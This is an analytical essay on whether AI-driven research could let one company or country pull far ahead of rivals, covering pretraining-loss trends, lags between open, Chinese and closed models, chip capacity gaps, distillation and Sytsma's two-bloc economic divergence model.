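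Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the ceiling to be just above human level. In 2025, developers were training the largest systems with close to 10²⁶ calculations. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs 10²⁴ from birth to age 30. Matching the brain's efficiency at learning would therefore be a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings, and much more improvement might be possible after that.

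Physical production also limits growth, because an AI's power depends partly on robots, power stations and weapons, which take time to build. At Davidson's early estimate of one doubling a year for physical capital, a leader whose six-month lead made its software 64 times as capable as its rival's would have only 1.4 times as many factories. Better software would help the leader build faster, but the ratio in software capability would still differ from the ratio in power, most of all when software is improving fastest.

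Chips would probably not stay fixed in reality either. Eth and Davidson hold them constant to see what software could do alone, and they think growth in computing power would make an explosion more likely.

### The sudden drop in OpenAI's loss

In late 2026, AI companies began to publish internal data that bear on whether progress is accelerating. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives measurements of the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen.

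GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive similarly fast, as soon as 2027.

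*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over three years at the earlier rate and less than six months at the later one.

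One would expect this pattern if AI had started to speed up its own development, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the fitted rate of 0.022 a year. This suggests that the loss hardly moved for long periods afterwards. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and a few months of data can't rule that out.

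Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. He points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

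Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) analyzes models that anyone can download and estimates how much their capability rises without a fall in loss. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. So a developer could gain on its rivals for some time without any change in its models' loss. A sharp fall in loss might also overstate how much more its models can do.

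That may have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two broader indexes of capability stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR has hypothesized that differences in how well models use longer answers could explain the discrepancy.

### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

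More direct evidence comes from a METR study of Anthropic, published in early November 2026. It found that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed, and METR guessed that AI had caused most of the speedup. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) works through what this implies for each part of the feedback loop.

He was most surprised by how much extra research labour a given improvement in AI produced. Capability had risen by about two years' worth of normal progress, which he would have expected to produce far less. He changed his view only slightly on whether a shortage of chips would hold that labour back. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed although its training compute grew no faster than before, which is evidence against the idea that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. But it is only weak evidence on whether a shortage of chips would stop the speed-up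 at several times the present pace. He also became slightly more confident that a given amount of research effort produces large gains.

Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". He thinks the AI Futures Project is more confident. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The update's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. This estimate is a good reason to expect automated research sooner, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. A single doubling of a company's research speed produces faster exponential growth, but superexponential growth would require the research to keep speeding up.

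The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, doubts that AI caused the change at Anthropic. OpenAI's models had also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. The likely cause then was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was about the same size, so it could have come from the same advance arriving later.

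Trends across the industry fit a single jump in the rate of progress fairly well. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In a separate analysis of data from 2023 onwards, Epoch AI tested how well several curves, including a hyperbolic one, predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of its four capability measures showed acceleration. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models, rather than a curve that kept getting steeper. A straight line on such an index may still represent exponential growth in usefulness.

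Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much AI helps with real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's real figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. This weakens forecasts that treat a benchmark score as a measure of research ability. It matters less for METR's study of Anthropic, which looked at how fast the company's own progress had become.

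Better data might not settle whether an explosion has begun. Ord shows that a curve can look explosive over any limited period and then level off, or look non-explosive and explode later, because whether growth is explosive depends on the curve's whole future course. He considers returns above 1 to be limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests that developers also report their generation times.

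### Faster progress without a runaway leader

AI progress can accelerate without any one developer pulling away from the others. On a chart of the best model available at each date, the line could get steeper because one company is pulling ahead, because all of them are improving faster, or because a company that was behind has overtaken the leader.

AI companies seem to have overtaken one another during the recent acceleration. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, which let it pass its rivals and dominate the frontier for a while. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when it caught up and took the lead. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Someone who looked only at OpenAI in early 2025 might have expected its lead to keep growing, and would have been wrong within about a year.

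Published loss curves don't show a leader pulling away from its rivals either, since Anthropic's loss and OpenAI's have both fallen. Showing that would require knowing how long the nearest rival took to match each of the leader's models. The power ratio would be rising only if that delay shrank more slowly than the doubling time, however steep the industry's curve became.

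## How quickly rivals catch up

How quickly a rival catches up with the leader depends largely on how much it can copy. This is why Davidson's main doubt about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that its technology might spread to other countries.

### How advances spread

Rivals can learn from the leader most easily when it publishes its work. In a study for Forethought, Davidson gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even an announcement can help. When OpenAI introduced o1, an early reasoning model, it showed a graph of how the model's performance rose with the computing power it used to answer. Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Some developers go further and release open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers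 a model learned in training, and then run the model or train it further.

Rivals can also learn from a leader's products. They can buy a chip, a phone or a robot and take it apart, and Davidson thinks no government could realistically stop another country from getting a single copy. Rivals can't take apart an AI that runs on its developer's computers, but they can send it thousands of questions and train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation.

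People who change jobs take unwritten know-how with them. Spies and hackers can steal designs, code or weights. Equipment also crosses borders illegally. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

A country could try to block all this, but its own companies would resist because they profit from selling abroad. A ban would also make the whole country poorer, even if it increased the country's share of world output. Davidson adds that many Americans would object to cutting off other democracies in order to dominate them. He thinks a small group that had seized power might manage it, because it could use obedient AIs to run the government and stop any trade that helped rivals.

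### Why production might move abroad

Davidson has a more specific reason to expect technology to spread. Suppose the United States is the first to develop AI that can do any intellectual work. That work would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are in other countries, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots and the next generation they built would both be in Germany.

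The American government could forbid such sales, but its AI companies would then lose much of their revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese suppliers. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if American AI is far ahead.

If the robots were made in Germany, an American company with a monopoly on the AI could still take most of the profits, while competition between several AI companies would leave more for the factory owners. American companies might also buy the factories, or tell their AIs not to help anyone copy the new technology. Davidson leaves these possibilities open. Ownership would probably matter less in a serious conflict, since Germany could take control of factories on its own soil.

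The argument works less well for AI research. A laboratory whose researchers were AIs could choose not to publish, sell anything or answer outside queries, and its researchers would not leave for a competitor. Davidson and Kokotajlo also expect a company to leak less than a country, because a company can coordinate its decisions better.

An AI-run laboratory would probably leak less often than a human one, but a single leak could erase most of its lead. A human researcher who defects knows only part of what the team knows, whereas a thief who copied the AI's weights would have the entire research staff. The thief would still need chips to run it. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many copies, so even a perfect theft would not make the two sides equal.

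### How long catching up took in the past

In the Cold War technology races that Bostrom discusses, the second country was never more than five years behind. The United States, for example, launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

The lag is harder to measure for the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion nine months later, but did not test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955. The lag was nine months or three years, depending on what counts as catching up, and estimates for AI also depend on that choice.

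In those races, both countries had large programmes under way at the same time. Catching up across a whole economy takes much longer. Forethought charts inflation-adjusted output per person from 1945 to 2022. By 2022, Japan and South Korea had each reached roughly $47,000, not far below America's $52,000. China had reached about $19,000 after decades of very fast growth, and India about $7,000.

India evidently needed more than access to foreign technology to catch up, since people there could read the same journals and buy many of the same machines. Even successful catch-up is slow by the standards of AI. A follower that grows five percentage points a year faster than the leader needs 14 years to halve the ratio between them.

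This suggests that in a takeover, rivals might copy the leader's AI long before they could copy the industry it had built. Matching the AI takes only one successful project, rather than the thousands of firms needed to match the industry.

### Leads among American developers

The leading American AI companies are at most a few months apart, judging by the models they release. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and the lead on that index changed repeatedly in the scores up to May 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it 23 days later. Google went ahead again with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and OpenAI passed that model after two weeks.

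Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April and scored slightly lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro had eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, released the same month, was about two months behind the leaders. The order of the companies means little, because their scores differ by only one or two points and the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide.

By December 2026 Anthropic was ahead on another index. No company kept the lead long enough to show a trend, so it is hard to say whether the gap between these companies is growing. If a small lead were already helping a company extend it, one would expect the leader to stay ahead, at least in the models the companies sell.

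### How far behind Chinese and open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights on their own computers. For each major open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. A month later it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed.

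This sawtooth pattern is one reason estimates differ. Epoch AI avoids depending on release days by averaging the lag over every day in a period. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The closed model counts as clearly better unless the open one scores higher in at least 5 percent of the random variations Epoch runs on the data. If the open model needed the higher estimated score, the lag would rise from four months to six.

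Other groups have made the comparison for particular skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking.

| Comparison | Lag | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, general ability (Raschka) | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3, 2026 | 71, 130 and 95 days at release for three earlier models |
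| Open models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months, January to May 2026 | 3 months, 2023 to October 2025 |
| Chinese models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average since 2023 | Between 4 and 14 months |
| Open models, length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months, September 2026 | – |
| Open models, hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months, July 2026 | 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |

The Chinese and open-weight comparisons overlap heavily, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. American companies publish open models too, but the best one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in December. The best Chinese open model was therefore about three months ahead of the best American one.

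The lag was longest, at 14 months, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. It hasn't fallen steadily since. By Epoch AI's more recent scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed OpenAI's o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. Kimi K2.6 followed in April and scored between GPT-5, then eight months old, and Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 explains that comparing a Chinese model with the next US model above or below it biases the estimate one way or the other, and prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' models.

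Whether the gap is shrinking also depends on the starting date. On the index yaroslavvb plots in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024 and had narrowed to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The two models came out less than a month apart, so starting from one release rather than the other can turn a shrinking gap into a growing one.

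Results on the same 17 benchmarks suggest that the shorter estimates understate how far behind open models are. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers tune their systems more aggressively to public tests.

A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind in a skill that matters for conflict. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent overall on a set of hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, about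 five months before Kimi's weights became public, so the lag in hacking was more than twice the 64-day lag on Raschka's measure.

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap in test scores fell to 6 percent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent in October. By both estimates, China was catching up in 2026, but a 3 percent gap in test scores does not mean one side has 3 percent less power. Scores also bunch together as models approach a test's maximum, even if their abilities still differ.

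### From months to a power ratio

According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open ones can.

Eth and Davidson think capability might double every month once AI does all the research. At that rate, a leader 4.4 months ahead would be 4.4 doublings ahead, or 21 times as capable as its follower. But the follower might not stay 4.4 months behind. Kokotajlo realised that if the leader stays the same number of ideas ahead while everyone's research speeds up, the follower needs less time to cover that gap.

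Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Projecting the same rates backwards puts open models nine months behind in September 2025. This fits AISI's range for hacking that year, but it is about three times the average lag that Epoch AI found for general ability. Because measures of the past gap differ this much, it would be risky to rely on the 11-month projection.

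### The gap in chips

China is much further behind in computing capacity than in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the centre's power from the number and size of the cooling units in satellite photographs, since cooling limits how much electricity the chips can use. They then combined this estimate with data on Huawei's sales to work out how many chips were probably running.

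Horinger's estimated capacity is equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI computing, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Allowing for the uncertainty, Horinger has between 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

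Comparing one site per country is crude, and two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. But production figures also suggest that China is behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

A ratio between rivals' capacities can also be converted into a lag. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a site one fourteenth the size of Colossus 2 would need 27 months to reach Colossus 2's current size. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, a producer with one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output would be about three and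 a half years behind. Both estimated lags assume that Chinese capacity grows as fast as the world's.

Export controls may prevent rivals from catching up. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink by a factor of more than six between 2026 and 2028 as Chinese factories increase production. But it also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Together, these changes would only about halve Nvidia's lead in total computing power.

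Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier partly because they need less computing power to follow than to lead. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower.

But a rival can match a model's score and still have less power than its owner. If two countries have equally good models and one has 14 times as many chips, that country can run about 14 times as many copies or let each copy work for longer. This would matter most when AIs did the research, because the country with more chips would have more researchers. Comparing only the models therefore understates the American lead, perhaps by a lot.

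### How much distillation explains

The American government attributes China's progress to distillation. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method is attractive because a developer can keep training on the answer to one expensive query.

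An American official said the US government believes large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was just one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

The stronger claim is open to doubt, because distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs a capable model of its own to train and the chips to train it. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Zhipu, another Chinese company, also reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents in 2026. Zhipu could not have done that only by copying answers from a weaker coder, although it could have combined distillation with its own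 training. On the other hand, the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

How long an American lead could last depends partly on whether China's progress comes mostly from distillation or from good engineering. If it comes mostly from distillation, American companies could lengthen their lead by restricting access to their models. If it comes mostly from engineering, they would lose sales and gain little time. Better evidence may come soon, since the United States is tightening its restrictions on both distillation and chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. If the gap clearly widened after a crackdown on distillation alone, that would support Washington's view, but if chip exports were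 tightened at the same time, the cause would be hard to identify.

### What released models leave out

These lags are all between models that the public can use, but developers finish models before they release them and may never release some. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI makes a similar point and gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons why a company might withhold its best model. Its data include a Google DeepMind mathematics system that Epoch AI lists as unreleased and can't score.

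The time a rival takes to catch up can differ by months depending on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it 13 months after the announcement and nine months after the release. The 13-month figure may be slightly too high, since the version OpenAI released was not identical to the one it had announced.

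The true lag is the measured lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If the measured lag is three months, and the leader waited six months to release its model while the follower waited one, the true lag is eight months. The length of tasks that AI can complete now doubles every 5.5 months, so at that rate the leader's model could complete tasks 2.7 times as long as the follower's. The measured lag of three months would imply only 1.5 times.

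A leading company has more reason to hold back its best models once they speed up its own research. It could earn money from weaker models while using the strongest ones to build their successors, and rivals can't distil a model they have no access to. The gap between released models might then stay at three or four months while the gap between internal models grew. Rivals and governments would need information from inside the company to notice.

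## A two-bloc model that sets feedback against catch-up

Growth models in which a small lead becomes total mostly leave out copying, while figures on how quickly rivals catch up don't show whether a lead helps the leader get further ahead. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, includes both effects in one model. It divides the world into two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and models the gaps between them rather than the size of either. Sytsma draws on Forethought's argument that a country might come to dominate through growth alone, but in his model the follower can copy the leader.

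Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps widening because of the feedback it sets off, so that nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes the direction in which the gap is moving, whereas Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" describes a lead of a certain size. A bloc could therefore have a decisive economic advantage while only slightly richer than its rival. Sytsma's concept also concerns income rather than force, and Sytsma leaves open whether the richer bloc could or would use its wealth to dominate the other.

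He assumes that AI can do any work a person can and stays under its operators' control. The model is therefore about one bloc dominating another, rather than AI systems escaping the control of both.

### Three gaps and what moves them

The technology gap, *x*, measures how much more the leader gets from each unit of work, whether a person or an AI does it. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much larger the leader's effective workforce is per inhabitant, counting both people and AI. The hardware gap, *h*, measures how much more infrastructure the leader has for running AI.

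Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. If the leader runs enough AI to do the work of nine extra people per inhabitant, and the follower runs enough to do the work of four, their effective workforces are 10 and 5 per inhabitant, and the deployment gap is 0.7.

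Because these are logarithms, the speed at which *x* changes is the growth-rate gap in technology. In the simplest model of takeover, the growth-rate gap is constant. In Sytsma's, it depends on how far ahead the leader already is:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + λ₂·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + λ₃·h + μ·y

(The λ and β here have nothing to do with those in Ord's equation for research.)

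The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which is extra growth from causes outside the model, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation. They fade away after a set period.

The three λ terms determine how each gap affects its own growth. If λ₁ is negative, the follower catches up in technology by copying and by doing its own research. A value of −0.14, for example, would close half the gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λ₁ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI more than copying helps the follower. Sytsma allows a positive value only for technology, and always makes λ₂ and λ₃ negative.

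The remaining terms link the gaps. β represents learning by doing, in which AI in use produces data and experience that help developers improve it. The leader can learn only from AI it has the hardware to run, so β multiplies the smaller of *z* and *h*. ρ represents the extra use that better AI attracts, and τ slows deployment when it gets ahead of hardware. μ represents reinvestment, in which a richer bloc can buy more chips and build more data centres.

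The last equation depends on the income gap, *y*, which also includes ordinary capital such as factories and machines:

y = 0.7·(x + z) + 0.3·(capital gap)

If investment responds quickly, the capital gap and *y* both soon equal *x* + *z*. A leader with technology twice as good and an effective workforce three times as large would then have six times the follower's income per person. If investment responds slowly, the same leader would start with 3.5 times the follower's income per person and approach six times as it built more factories. When hardware is scarce, *h* replaces *z* in the income gap, because AI can't produce anything without hardware to run it.

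### When a lead widens

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the head start has faded. The first two equations become

dx/dt = λ₁·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λ₂·z

If the follower is catching up in both technology and deployment, λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative. The technology gap grows only if learning by doing adds more than catch-up removes, which requires z/x to be greater than −λ₁/β. The deployment gap grows only if z/x is less than −ρ/λ₂. Both gaps can keep growing together only if some value of z/x lies between these limits, which is the case when

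βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side is the strength of the loop in which better AI leads to more use, which leads to better AI. The right side is the product of the two catch-up rates. A lead of any size eventually grows if the loop is stronger and shrinks if catch-up is stronger.

Any positive λ₁ satisfies this loop condition, because λ₂ is negative and makes the right side negative. Sytsma points this out in a note, although he also gives a separate condition for divergence, λ₁ + λ₂ > 0, which seems to require strong self-reinforcement. The size of λ₁ affects only how fast the lead widens.

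When hardware is scarce, the leader learns from the AI it can run rather than the AI it would like to run. If capital moves quickly, the equations that matter are

dx/dt = λ₁·x + β·h

dh/dt = μ·(x + h) + λ₃·h

The same reasoning gives a different rule:

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

The loop now runs from income to chips, from chips to better AI, and from better AI back to income. ρ no longer appears because extra demand for AI doesn't help a bloc that has no chips to meet it. Reinvestment appears on both sides of the rule because it strengthens the loop and offsets some of the follower's catch-up in hardware.

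Scarce hardware usually slows the leader down, since buying chips and building data centres takes longer than installing software. But if the leader reinvests enough, the shortage can protect its lead, because the follower can't afford to build as fast.

### Four examples

Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four sets of values. The table shows the result of applying both rules to each set. Its last column gives the long-run path that the equations imply when capital moves quickly.

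| Example | Ample hardware: βρ and λ₁λ₂ | Scarce hardware: βμ and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) | Long-run path of the log gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 and 0.0625 | 0.0005 and 0.06 | Halve every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 and 0.0225 | 0.01 and 0.015 | Halve every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 and 0.04 | 0.09 and 0.02 | Double every 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 and −0.01 | 0.015 and 0.005 | Double every 5 years |

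Doubling the log gap squares the ratio, so a leader 10 times as rich as the follower would become 100 times as rich. The ratio grows faster than on an ordinary exponential path, where it would double at fixed intervals.

In the development flywheel, a lead can widen even though nothing about the technology is self-reinforcing. Sytsma assumes that the follower catches up fairly quickly in technology, deployment and hardware, and that the AI is no more productive than a person. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so their product is 0.81, while the product of the two catch-up rates, each 0.2, is only 0.04. With unlimited hardware, the log gap would double every year. But deployment soon outgrows the available hardware, and the doubling time lengthens to four and a half years. The lead still widens because the loop through reinvestment is also stronger than catch-up.

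In the stable-gap example, the lead shrinks only because hardware is scarce, and it shrinks so slowly that the leader is still well ahead after 20 years. If hardware were plentiful, the log gap would double about every five years. Sytsma varied the values in each example by 20 percent and almost always got the same kind of outcome. But raising μ in this example by 30 percent, from 0.05 to 0.065, would make the lead widen. A programme to relieve a chip shortage could therefore cause the gap to grow.

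### What 4,000 runs produced

Nobody knows the real values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. He chose each parameter independently, with every value in its range equally likely.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, technology | −0.30 to 0.50 | Studies of how fast research becomes obsolete, and estimates of a software explosion |
| λ₂, deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
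| λ₃, hardware | About −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| μ, reinvestment | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP |
| β and ρ, the deployment loop | 0 to 1 | No historical precedent |
| φ, ξ and ψ, the head start | 0 to 1 a year | Chosen to cover mild and extreme cases |

The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it began to fade. It measures how long the leader gets extra growth, not how many months ahead the leader is. Two years of extra growth would make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

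Sytsma singles out runs in which the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income per person by year 20. A leader that started out equal would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to get that far ahead. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending 10 times the follower's entire income, assuming equal populations.

| Head start | Capital | Lead shrinks | Lead widens, below 100-fold by year 20 | 100-fold gap by year 20 |
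|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The lead shrinks in about a fifth of the runs however long the head start lasts, because the rules for divergence don't include φ, ξ or ψ. The head start determines only how large the gaps are when the feedback takes over.

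If those gaps are twice as large, the leader reaches any later level earlier by one doubling time of the log gap, or about four and a half years in the flywheel example. With a longer head start, more of the diverging runs therefore pass the 100-fold line before year 20. Slow capital has the opposite effect because it delays income growth without stopping the divergence.

The label "diverging" also covers some very mild cases. In the runs where the lead was widening but had not reached 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years. Many governments would hardly consider that decisive, even if the gap would eventually become enormous.

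Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produces the gap alone, partly because deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage, after which reinvestment matters more. In a newsletter post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

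### How the ranges shape the results

The figure of 96 percent depends heavily on the range used for λ₁, so it doesn't by itself show that self-reinforcing technology is the most likely cause of economic dominance in the real world. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of it is positive, and every positive value makes the lead widen.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have had self-reinforcing technology. Roughly 78 percent of these reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who put the chance of self-reinforcing technology at only 20 percent but kept the rest of Sytsma's assumptions would expect a 100-fold gap in about 20 percent of runs, rather than 51 percent.

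The range for the deployment loop also favours divergence. β and ρ each average 0.5, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of the two catch-up rates averages only 0.034 when the follower is catching up in technology. With plentiful hardware, the lead would shrink in about 5 percent of all runs. Most runs in which it does shrink therefore seem to depend on scarce hardware, as in the stable-gap example.

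The upper limit of 0.50 for λ₁ has a further problem. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research might speed up software progress. He takes a fourfold speed-up, counts half of software progress as relevant, and assumes the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after rivals copy it. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down.

That number seems to be the difference between the leader's and the follower's annual rates of technological growth. In the model, though, λ₁ is multiplied by the existing technology gap, so the two are equivalent only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is 3, a λ₁ of 0.5 makes the leader pull away three times as fast as the estimate justifies. The upper part of the range may therefore overstate how fast the leader pulls away, especially once it is far ahead.

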